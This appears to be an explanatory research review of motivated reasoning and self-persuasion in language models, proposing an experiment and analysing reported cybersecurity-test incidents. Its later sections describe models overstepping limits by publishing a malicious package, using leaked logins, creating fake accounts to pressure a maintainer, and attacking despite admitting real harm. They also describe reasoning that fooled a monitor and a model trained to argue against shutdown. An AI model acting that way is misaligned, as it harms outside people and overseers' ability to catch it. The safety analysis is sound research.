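| Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Recommending a smaller reward now | Recommending a larger reward later |
| Recommending a larger reward later | Recommending a smaller reward now |

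The researchers trained Llama with ten rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, Llama wrote 16 responses to each question, each with reasoning and an answer. The researchers scored the responses, then trained Llama to make the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The scores depended on what Llama recommended or agreed to do, with a penalty for using the wrong format, but not on how good the reasoning was. The principles appeared only in the tests, so Llama had never practised arguing around them.

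Over the rounds, Llama followed the principles less and less in all five settings, and it increasingly misread them or played them down in its reasoning. In one case, it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would make people angry and so help the fight against racism. In another, it was supposed to favour long-term benefit but recommended the immediate reward, saying it might not need the money in a year.

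To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rose steadily during training. To check Gemini's ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale. The two scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they split the scale into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but all 50 examples came from one setting and one round of training, and the check is weaker because the only human rater knew the hypothesis.

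Reasoning of this kind can also mislead a small model that checks it for violations, even when that model would have judged the answer correctly without reading the reasoning.

Howe and Carroll also ran each version of the experiment only once, with about 60 test questions per setting, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs. In the four settings about risk and delay, they asked Llama what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, so the test itself put the answer before the reasoning. When they instead told Llama to follow the principles from the start, it complied more on average. In most settings, compliance still fell during training and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly.

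The experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from rewards for its answers and then defend that preference against arguments that weren't in its training. It does this again in every new context where the same conflict arises. The experiment doesn't show that Llama persuaded itself, because training had already given it the preference and the researchers didn't test whether it would have answered differently without the reasoning.

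### Training on written reasons

The same route can have good results if developers choose the conclusions and the reasons well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime in three kinds of fictional scenario. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

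They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses tended to discuss ethics and values as well as avoid the bad action. Training on the responses generated with the best version of the instructions reduced the rate to about 3%.

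Training on a much smaller dataset, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced the rate to about 1%. Sonnet 4 wrote the answers itself, then rewrote them with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles in view. Without that final rewrite, the rate was 19%. Sonnet 4 was fairly literally trained on its own justifications, since it learned to give without prompting the kind of reasons it had first given with help.

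The reasons may not have convinced the model the way an argument might convince a person. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a much simpler case. They used only mathematics problems to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put its final answer in a box. On other questions, the model boxed its answer 10.3% of the time. When each training example also began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%.

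But a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised the rate to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require the reason. They suggest that the rest occurs because the trained model writes the sentence about boxes and then continues consistently with it. Training would then work partly through the context window, by teaching the model to write a statement that influences its next words.

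However, some of the benefit doesn't need new reasoning. *SIGMA* (2026) trained a model on reasoning about written rules of conduct, then switched its reasoning off. The model did worse on two or three of four safety tests, but overall it still did better than the original model without reasoning.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. Reasons written by GPT-4.1 produced stronger versions of both behaviours than reasons written by Qwen, the opposite of what we would expect if models learned more from their own reasons. But GPT-4.1 may just have made a better case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Training Qwen on its own reasons did, however, do less damage to its ability to answer difficult science questions.

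Changes to a model's weights outlast the conversation, but how long they last depends on later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from training on Anthropic's principles survived later reinforcement learning, though that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further training on ordinary tasks unrelated to the trained values could erase the behaviour while leaving the model's general abilities intact.

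The best evidence on authorship in training comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. The models then chose between six replies in new situations, and also answered types of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how they would cope with or explain an event. On these new question types, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%.

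The effect also appeared in unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" as models trained on reactions from someone who feels capable.

In three of the models, the researchers presented the same sentences in four different ways. These are the increases in percentage points:

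| Presentation in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Most of the effect remained when the thoughts were presented as Sam's, so it came mainly from their content. Presenting them as the model's own replies added 3.5 to 5.6 points. The word "I" can't explain this increase, because the thought record was also in the first person and had a smaller effect than Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model producing the reactions as its own replies, though the four versions also differed in format. The thoughts were reactions, not arguments, so nobody knows whether arguments for a disputed claim would show the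 same difference.

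## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Cummins and colleagues varied who supplied the essay about Putin, and Lehr and colleagues, in their original studies, varied whether the writer had a choice. Neither varied both. A single experiment could do so, while also varying the side the essay takes and the writer. The design below is one proposal, and the results in its worked example are invented.

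### The design

The experimenter starts with a disputed claim, such as that cities should ban private cars from their centres. A coin toss decides whether a model must write a 600-word essay for or against the ban. The model then answers questions about the ban. If it reasons soundly, its average answer should be the same whichever side it was assigned.

The experiment varies three other things:

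- The writer is the tested model itself, another copy of it in a separate conversation, or a different model.
- The essay stands in the assistant's turn or in the user's turn.
- The instruction either assigns the side or offers a choice while hinting, as Lehr and colleagues did, that an essay on the coin's side would be more useful.

With two sides, the design has 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, but only 20 are distinct. An essay in the user's turn always goes to a fresh copy that didn't write it, so "the model itself" and "another copy" are the same condition there.

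In the assistant's turn, essays from these two writers should also lead to the same average answer, because a model computes the same numbers for text it generated and for text someone pasted in. Including both checks the procedure, since if the averages differ by more than chance, something besides the visible essay, such as hidden reasoning, has probably reached the model. The safest precaution is to use open-weight models with reasoning switched off, so that the experimenter controls every token.

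Each essay stays in the conversation where the model wrote it, and a fresh copy of the model also reads it below the instruction that produced it. The reader and the writer then have the same arguments and the same information about how the essay came about. The experimenter also swaps essays between instructions, so that an essay the model was ordered to write also appears after an instruction that offers a choice. This lets the experimenter measure the effect of choice with the wording fixed, which the GPT-4o study couldn't do.

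A model might take a pasted essay as a sign of what the user thinks. To reduce this risk, the user says in every condition that they are collecting essays on both sides and have no view of their own.

The main experiment doesn't state who wrote the essay, because saying so might itself affect the results. Kumaran and colleagues eliminated Gemma's tendency to stick with its first answer by attributing that answer to another model, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author of a patch changed little. A smaller follow-up could label the same essays with true and false authorship.

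Some models will refuse to argue one side, or will use the offered choice to argue the other. Those conversations stay in the analysis under the side assigned by coin flip, as Vaidis and colleagues kept students who defied the instructions. Keeping them matters most if refusals are more common in some conditions than in others. In one of Bose's experiments, where a model had to divide points between two groups, refusals ranged from 0 to 23.8% across conditions.

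### What the controls rule out

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same question in a fresh context | The model held this view all along |
| A neutral essay of equal length | Any long piece of writing moves the answer |
| A two-sided essay on the same claim | Any discussion of the topic moves the answer |
| The assignment without an essay | Preparing to argue a side is enough |

The neutral essay matters most for before-and-after comparisons, because students in the 39-laboratory replication became more favourable to higher fees even after writing about something else. The last control follows Greenwald, whose students changed their opinions before writing anything.

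The two-sided essay also gives a benchmark for how much ordinary reflection changes the model's answer. If support for the car ban rises from 50 to 55 after a balanced essay, the model may have rated the case for the ban as stronger after weighing both sides. A rise beyond 55 after a one-sided essay is harder to justify that way.

Another check from Khullar and colleagues would be useful here. In their multiple-choice tests, a model rated every option, picked one and then rated them all again. If all the ratings rise, picking an option isn't the cause. The equivalent for essays is to ask the model about a second claim the essay never mentioned, to see whether a favourable essay makes it more favourable about everything.

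### Four ways to measure the answer

Ratings from 0 to 100 are easy to collect from any model, but small details of the prompt can change them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes moral judgements that changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". It also cites evidence that a model's scores on personality and attitude questionnaires often fail to predict how it behaves in interactive tasks.

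Answer probabilities are more sensitive. Instead of asking for a rating, the experimenter reads the scores that the model computes for "agree" and "disagree" as the next token. If d is the difference between the two scores, the probability of "agree" is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

T is a number that scales the difference d. A difference of 3.3 gives a probability of 96% when T is 1, but 73% when T is 3.3. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's raw probabilities were too extreme, and they set T to 3.3 so that its confidence matched its accuracy on questions about latitude. A disputed claim has no right answer to calibrate against, so it would be better to report the change in d itself.

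This measure also requires access to the scores, and it captures only the model's immediate answer, which might differ from the one it would give after reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) examines a related gap between the answers a model states and the beliefs its probabilities reveal.

To test choices of action, the experiment could ask the model to send a city's spare funds either to a trial of car-free streets or to a new car park. Geng and colleagues needed another model to classify compromises as for or against a position, so the options should leave no room for a compromise. However, a model can choose the car park for reasons unrelated to the ban, such as cost. Each choice also gives little information, so the experiment needs many of them.

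Probes can measure a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says, but their readings can change meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The training questions covered general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Some followed a prompt announcing "opposite day", when the model was supposed to answer wrongly, so that the probe would track truth rather than the expected answer.

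The researchers then pasted in a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The probe still worked for general facts, but it reversed for questions about the model's consciousness, and answers the researchers had classed as false now looked true. In Gemma, accuracy on those questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe also reversed when Gemma had generated its own side of the conversation.

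A probe that passes a check on general facts can therefore still give misleading readings on the essay's topic. If its readings shift with the ratings, that is more evidence of a change, but it doesn't show a deeper change than the ratings do.

### A model that stays in role

A model that has just argued for the car ban may answer the next question as an advocate of the ban. This could produce an authorship effect without any persuasion, because only the writer was asked to be an advocate. Lampinen and colleagues found that probe readings also change with the role. When they pasted in a debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading shifted back and forth with each change of speaker.

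Telling the model to give its true opinion may not end the role, since Lehr and colleagues did this and still found large shifts. A stronger test would give the model a new job after the essay. Half the conversations would go straight to the question, while in the other half the user would first say that the writing task is over and ask for neutral advice to a city planner. If the shift disappears in the second group, the model was probably staying in role.

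The experimenter can also have the model write the same essay as a speech by a character in a story. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes after stories than after conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. If a shift remains after the ordinary essay but not after the speech, the arguments alone can't explain it.

Neither test is perfect. A new job might introduce a new role, such as a planner who values balance. And if a model stays in role whatever the user says, its answers will look like those of a model that has changed its stated belief.

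### A model that guesses the purpose

Participants in an experiment may work out what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that allow this demand characteristics, a term from Orne's 1962 work. People may be less suggestible than researchers feared. In a test with more than 12,000 participants, telling them the hypothesis did not change the effects, according to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026).

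Models can be much more sensitive to such cues. Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, repeats classic psychology experiments with and without naming them in the prompt. It also compares the textbook version of each task with one that has the same structure but invented content, which the model is less likely to have seen in training.

Naming the Asch conformity experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate from 0 to 83.3% when the task was to compare the lengths of lines, as in the original. The rate rose from 0 to 39.2% when the task used strings of invented symbols instead of lines.

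Naming an experiment in the prompt doesn't always produce the textbook result. Bose also tested sunk cost, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. In people, earlier spending raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, the difference was never more than 1.9 points, whether or not the prompt named the effect and whether the project was familiar or invented. But the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects, which may have made the right choice too obvious.

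Another test concerned whether people avoid risk more when a choice is described in terms of gains than of losses. Naming the experiment had a larger effect on invented content than on the textbook version, so the model can't have been simply repeating a memorised figure. It may have learned the general pattern that such experiments are supposed to show. However, Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference could come from the particular stories.

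The proposed experiment would use three descriptions of the task. One calls it routine writing, another calls it a study of cognitive dissonance, and the last adds a false prediction that writers usually move away from the side they argue. Bose suggested testing incorrect labels but hasn't done so. If the ratings move in whichever direction is predicted, they reflect what the model thinks the experimenter expects. If the shift is the same under all three descriptions, guessing what the experimenter expects is an unlikely explanation.

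Half the topics should be invented, such as whether a fictional island should close its ferry port. However, an essay on an invented topic could have a large content effect without any fault in the model's reasoning, because the model has no other information about the topic. When Bose showed gpt-oss-120B an arbitrary number and then asked it to estimate a quantity, the model returned almost exactly that number if the quantity was invented, but the number had no effect if the model could already answer the question. Returning the number may have been reasonable when the model had nothing else to base an estimate on. Every reader and writer should therefore see a short fact sheet with evidence for both sides of each invented topic.

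### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose support for the car ban averages 52 out of 100 in a fresh context, 50 after a neutral essay and 51 after a two-sided one. The one-sided essays give these averages:

| Writer | Position | Instruction | Support after heads | Support after tails | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | User's turn | Assigned | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Same model | User's turn | Choice | 61 | 39 | 11 |
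| Same model | Assistant's turn | Assigned | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| Same model | Assistant's turn | Choice | 67 | 33 | 17 |
| Different model | User's turn | Assigned | 61 | 39 | 11 |
| Different model | Assistant's turn | Assigned | 62 | 38 | 12 |

Half the gap between heads and tails is the average shift towards the side of the essay. It doesn't depend on which baseline we use, but the baseline shows whether the two sides moved the answer equally. Compared with the neutral essay, they did: each of the model's own assigned essays moved a reader by 10 points. The effects are:

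content effect = 10

authorship effect = 14 − 10 = 4

choice effect = 17 − 14 = 3

In the remaining rows, moving a different model's essay into the assistant's turn adds only 1 point (12 − 11), so about 3 of the 4 points of the authorship effect seem to depend on the model's own style. Readers who learn that the writer had a choice also shift by 1 point more (11 − 10), so only 2 of the 3 points of the choice effect are specific to the writer.

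Now suppose the writers' results stay the same, but readers of the model's own essays shift by 14 points when the writer was assigned a side and by 17 when the writer had a choice.

| Effect | Original example | With the larger reader shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 10 | 14 |
| Authorship | 4 | 0 |
| Choice, among writers | 3 | 3 |
| Choice, among readers | 1 | 3 |

This pattern would count against self-persuasion, because reading the essay shifts the model as much as writing it does, and the offer of a choice has the same effect when someone else received it. But in both cases, a researcher who tested only writers would see a 14-point shift that grows to 17 with choice, which is roughly what Lehr and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

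An estimate of zero is convincing only if it is precise. A 95% confidence interval from −1 to 1 would rule out any authorship effect that matters much, but one from −6 to 6 would not. In the original example, the 4 points would support self-persuasion only if they also remained in the tests for staying in role and guessing the purpose.

### Topics and wordings as the sample

More chats about Putin would not have shown how GPT-4o responds to other topics. Lin uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that this makes confidence intervals too narrow. Similarly, consistency between runs supports conclusions only about the particular prompt and model used, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate text.

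To generalise, the experiment has to sample topics and wordings in the way a survey samples people. If the authorship effect varies between them, its uncertainty is roughly:

standard error = √(topic variance / topics + wording variance / wordings + run variance / runs)

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 8 points between topics, 3 between wordings and 10 between runs, where a run is one matched set of conversations with writers and readers. The same 960 runs then give very different precision:

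| Topics | Wordings | Runs of each pairing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 960 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 96 | 10 | 1 | 1.3 |

Calculating the standard error only from the variation between runs in the first design would give 0.3. That is correct for one topic in one wording, but we can infer almost nothing from it about other topics. With the last design, an authorship effect of 4 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.5.

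The opposite mistake is to run each prompt once and treat chance variation as an effect of the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, where researchers treat a few chosen examples as the whole range. The remedy is a statistical model that estimates the variation between topics, wordings and runs separately, which requires repeating at least some pairings of topic and wording.

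The models tested are also a sample, and Lin suggests that it takes about 20 to estimate how much results vary between models. Testing three or four can show how those models behave but can't support a claim about language models in general.

The experimenter should choose the topics and wordings and register the three main comparisons before seeing any results. Drawing ten wordings at random from a larger set would prevent pilot results from influencing the choice of wording, as one did in the Putin study.

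### How long a shift lasts

Deleting the whole conversation would simply return the model to a fresh context, so the useful tests leave something behind.

In one test, the model writes its essay and rates the ban. The experimenter then replaces the essay with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's answers, but leaves the rating visible and asks the model to rate the ban again. If the shift remains, the earlier rating is enough to sustain it without the arguments. In a companion test, the experimenter removes the rating and leaves the essay.

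In another condition, a summary of about 100 words replaces the conversation. A summary can record the same event as a task ("The user requested an essay for the ban") or as a conclusion ("we established that the ban would work"). The experimenter should therefore use several summaries, and present each to one fresh copy of the model as a record of its own work and to another as a record of someone else's. Khullar and colleagues didn't test how summaries affect the bias they found.

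Saved memory works similarly, except that the note reappears in a new conversation. Asking the model about the ban after several unrelated tasks would show whether the note still affects the answer when nothing else in the context window concerns cars.

### How the shift grows with the arguments

Longer essays usually contain more arguments, so the experimenter should vary length and the number of arguments separately, for example with one, three or nine arguments in 300 or 900 words. A long essay with one argument has to repeat it, and repetition may have an effect of its own. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studied repeated statements in simulated social media feeds and found that the effect of repetition on ratings depended on the model.

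Geng and colleagues had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political text. With conservative texts, the models' answers generally changed more as the text got longer. With progressive texts, any change usually appeared early. An experiment that tests only one length could miss a slow rise or an early plateau.

The content effect should grow with the number of good arguments, whoever wrote them. If the authorship effect also grows as the model writes more arguments, producing reasons seems to matter, as self-persuasion requires. If the authorship effect is just as large after a single sentence stating a position, it looks more like commitment, similar to Gemma's tendency to stick with a one-letter answer.

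## What this means for long agent runs and planted text

GPT-4o's higher rating of Putin had no consequences and disappeared when Lehr and colleagues closed the chat. A changed answer can do more damage in an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself using software tools. Suppose an agent clearing out old files wrongly writes at step 12 that a database is only a test copy. If it deletes the database at step 300 because of that sentence, the company loses its data whether or not the model had persuaded itself of anything.

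Drift becomes a safety problem when four conditions hold at once:

- The text stays in the context window, or the model saves it somewhere it will read again.
- Later steps rely on the text.
- No outside evidence corrects it.
- The model can act on it.

Long tasks tend to bring these conditions together, because more steps can build on an early sentence and a person checks fewer of them. Geng and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a model more as they keep using it, so they may check it less as drift has more time to build up.

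Saved memory weakens the protection that a fresh context normally gives. If an agent keeps a note m from an earlier session, the next session starts from p(y | x, m) instead of p(y | x). The note is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, so it can keep the conclusion and leave out the doubts. An agent that found two signs that the database was a copy and one that it wasn't might save only "test copy". The next session could repeat the claim in its own notes, making it look as if two sessions had confirmed it. Geng and colleagues mention saved memory as a reason to worry about drift, but they didn't test it.

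### An attack inside a supposed simulation

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four such incidents. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits.

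The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It learned that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so it published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

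Early in the run, Mythos 5 came close to stopping. At action 81 of 1,881, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged, but the authorities and the date were both genuine.

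Its later reasoning relied on this assumption. When it needed money for a phone number, it considered that a simulated payment service might have a button for faking payments. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Over the whole run, its reasoning described 72% of the results it received as part of the simulation, did not address whether another 27% were simulated, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1%.

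### False instructions or self-persuasion?

Anthropic first described the incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and mostly blamed the set-up. It had told the models they had no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so the models arguably had good reason to think everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic said this account had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

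The main evidence for bias is that separate copies of Mythos 5 read the same results very differently. When Anthropic showed them each result without the earlier context, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. But these copies saw neither the false instruction nor the earlier reasoning, and Anthropic asked them directly whether the result was real. So we can't use the gap between 79% and 1% to measure how much the model's own text contributed.

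A model that trusts the instruction should discount some evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the instruction makes a reasonable model 99% sure that it is in a simulation. It then sees something that is four times as likely on the real internet. The probability that the internet is real rises only from 1% to 4%. After five independent signs of this strength, however, it should be:

4⁵ / (4⁵ + 99) = 1,024 / 1,123 = 91%

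The signs in the real run weren't independent, because an elaborate simulation could produce many of them together. Still, Mythos 5 should have become less sure of the simulation over time, and it became surer. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems:

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real effect |
|---|---|
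| Shortly after it decided to upload the package (about action 70) | About 88% |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| From action 250 to the first summary of the context (about action 870) | About 5–25% |
| Between the first and second summaries, including when it published the package | Near 0% |
| After the second summary (about action 1,690) | About 40%, then about 30% |

The instruction was the same throughout, so it can't explain the fall by itself. New evidence can't easily explain the fall either, since most of the evidence pointed to a real system. Some of the fall may reflect what the model was doing at the time, because looking for an email provider is less harmful than planning an attack. But the figure was also near zero when the model published the package. The model's growing record of its own actions and claims probably helped sustain the assumption.

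The assumption may not have caused the attack. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real far more often (88% of the time, up from about 11%), but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much the same as before. If it had attacked because it had talked itself into believing in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. The result better fits motivated reasoning, in which the model talks of a simulation to justify a plan it is already following.

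Something closer to self-persuasion happened when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5. Sometimes the model admitted a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate from 5% to 1 or 2% while explaining why it was going ahead, despite having no new evidence. But it may have been defending itself to the questioner, since it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic called the answer a private note and in 13% otherwise.

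The false instruction therefore probably explains how the assumption began, but not why it grew stronger. To show self-persuasion in the strict sense, Anthropic would have to give copies of Mythos 5 the same instructions and evidence, but present the earlier reasoning to some as their own and to others as someone else's.

Another incident suggests that mistaken beliefs are only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

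Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A sincere belief that nobody could get hurt can't explain those attacks, wherever the belief came from. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

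### Why planted text matters anyway

Text planted in a model's turn may persuade the model by its content alone, even if the model doesn't favour its own words. For example, in its monitoring test, Anthropic gave the transcript of the PyPI attack to a monitor based on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. The monitor hadn't written any of that reasoning, but was still convinced by it that the activity was permitted.

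Planted reasoning can also decide what an agent does next. In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into an outside company's system and stopped after recognising the company's name. Anthropic re-ran the model from that point and planted different openings in its reasoning:

| Opening of the model's reasoning | Runs in which it backed off |
|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 5.5% |
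| A neutral statement | 14% |
| A statement that the situation was real | 100% |
| A statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |

A planted statement made this model safer or more dangerous, depending on what the statement was. Anthropic didn't put the same statements in a user's message at that point, so the test doesn't show whether the effect depended on where the statements appeared.

Where planted text appears could matter because a model has more obvious reason to question a web page or an email, which a stranger may have written, than a sentence in its own turn. Wang and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned planted text unless someone asked about it, so both the model and its user may miss the problem. Saved notes carry a similar risk if anyone besides the agent can edit them. Researchers have also reported that prompting can get a model to argue itself out of a refusal.

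### Safeguards and what they cost

The evidence is strongest for reviewing work in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own patches more accurately that way, and Anthropic's fresh copies recognised most of the evidence that Mythos 5 had dismissed. Whether the reviewer should see the model's reasoning depends on the case. Hiding it helped the monitor catch Mythos 5, but would have made the same monitor miss the research model, whose reasoning was the only clear sign that it had harmed anyone. Running one review with the reasoning and one without would cover both cases, but would take roughly twice the computation.

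False alarms are another drawback. The automatic filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth, but Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the intended work.

Outside evidence can correct an early assumption if it is clear enough. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The research model also avoided unmistakably real targets, but it then always searched for others that might be simulated.

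Letting the agent investigate is less reliable. The research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Asking the people in charge wouldn't have helped either, because Anthropic and its testing partner also believed that the network was closed. Someone had to test the connection directly before the run, which takes time.

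The assumption to check may also be about permission. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, it always answered that it had none. A specific question like this takes little effort, but someone has to know to ask it.

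Reminders are easy to add too, but their effect fades quickly. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to use only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's own activity creates momentum. But those three turns seem to come from the original run, so the model would have read a transcript in which it had already ignored the reminder. Replacing them with three turns of unrelated text would help show whether distance alone weakens the reminder.

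There is less evidence for having an agent write the opposing case. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, asking models to consider both sides slowed the rise in their confidence, but He and colleagues got mixed results from having a copy argue the other side. In a similar Anthropic test, a simulated user told the research model that it was applying a double standard to the evidence. The model always admitted at least some bias, but changed its conclusion only 28% of the time. None of these tests had an agent write the case against its own plan before acting. Doing so would add text to every important decision and could make a model abandon a sound conclusion, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave criticism too much weight.

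Dropping old reasoning keeps later steps from building on any mistakes in it, but also removes information they might need. Summaries keep some of that information and may keep the mistakes too. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 acknowledged real effects less often after the first summary and more often after the second. Two summaries in one run show little more than that summarising doesn't reliably help.

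Labeling text with its source is also unproven for long runs. Naming the author had mixed effects on how models judged short answers and patches, and those tests didn't cover notes an agent saves for itself. The software would have to add the labels, because anyone who can plant a sentence in plain text can also plant a false label. Anthropic already does something similar when it ties a model's reasoning to the exact conversation before it. That can expose tampering, but it doesn't address the model's own mistakes.

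Agents also need a way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the command didn't work, and the model went on to attack an outside system. When Anthropic gave the research model a working exit, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. Once it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs. But an easy exit could lead an agent to abandon difficult tasks it could have finished.

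Anthropic faced a similar trade-off in training. Some of its tasks were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting this. Anthropic left them out of Mythos 5's training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

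### Keeping the ability to change course

A model that never let its reasoning affect its actions would be safe from some of these problems, but it couldn't correct itself. The research model stopped its attack because it recognised a real company and acted on that. Its reasoning was an unreliable safeguard, since only 5.5% of replays ended the same way, but nobody else was there to stop the attack.

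Telling a model to stick to its first view wouldn't solve the problem either. It might have helped Mythos 5 at action 81, when it suspected that PyPI was real, but its first view had come from Anthropic's prompt and was wrong.
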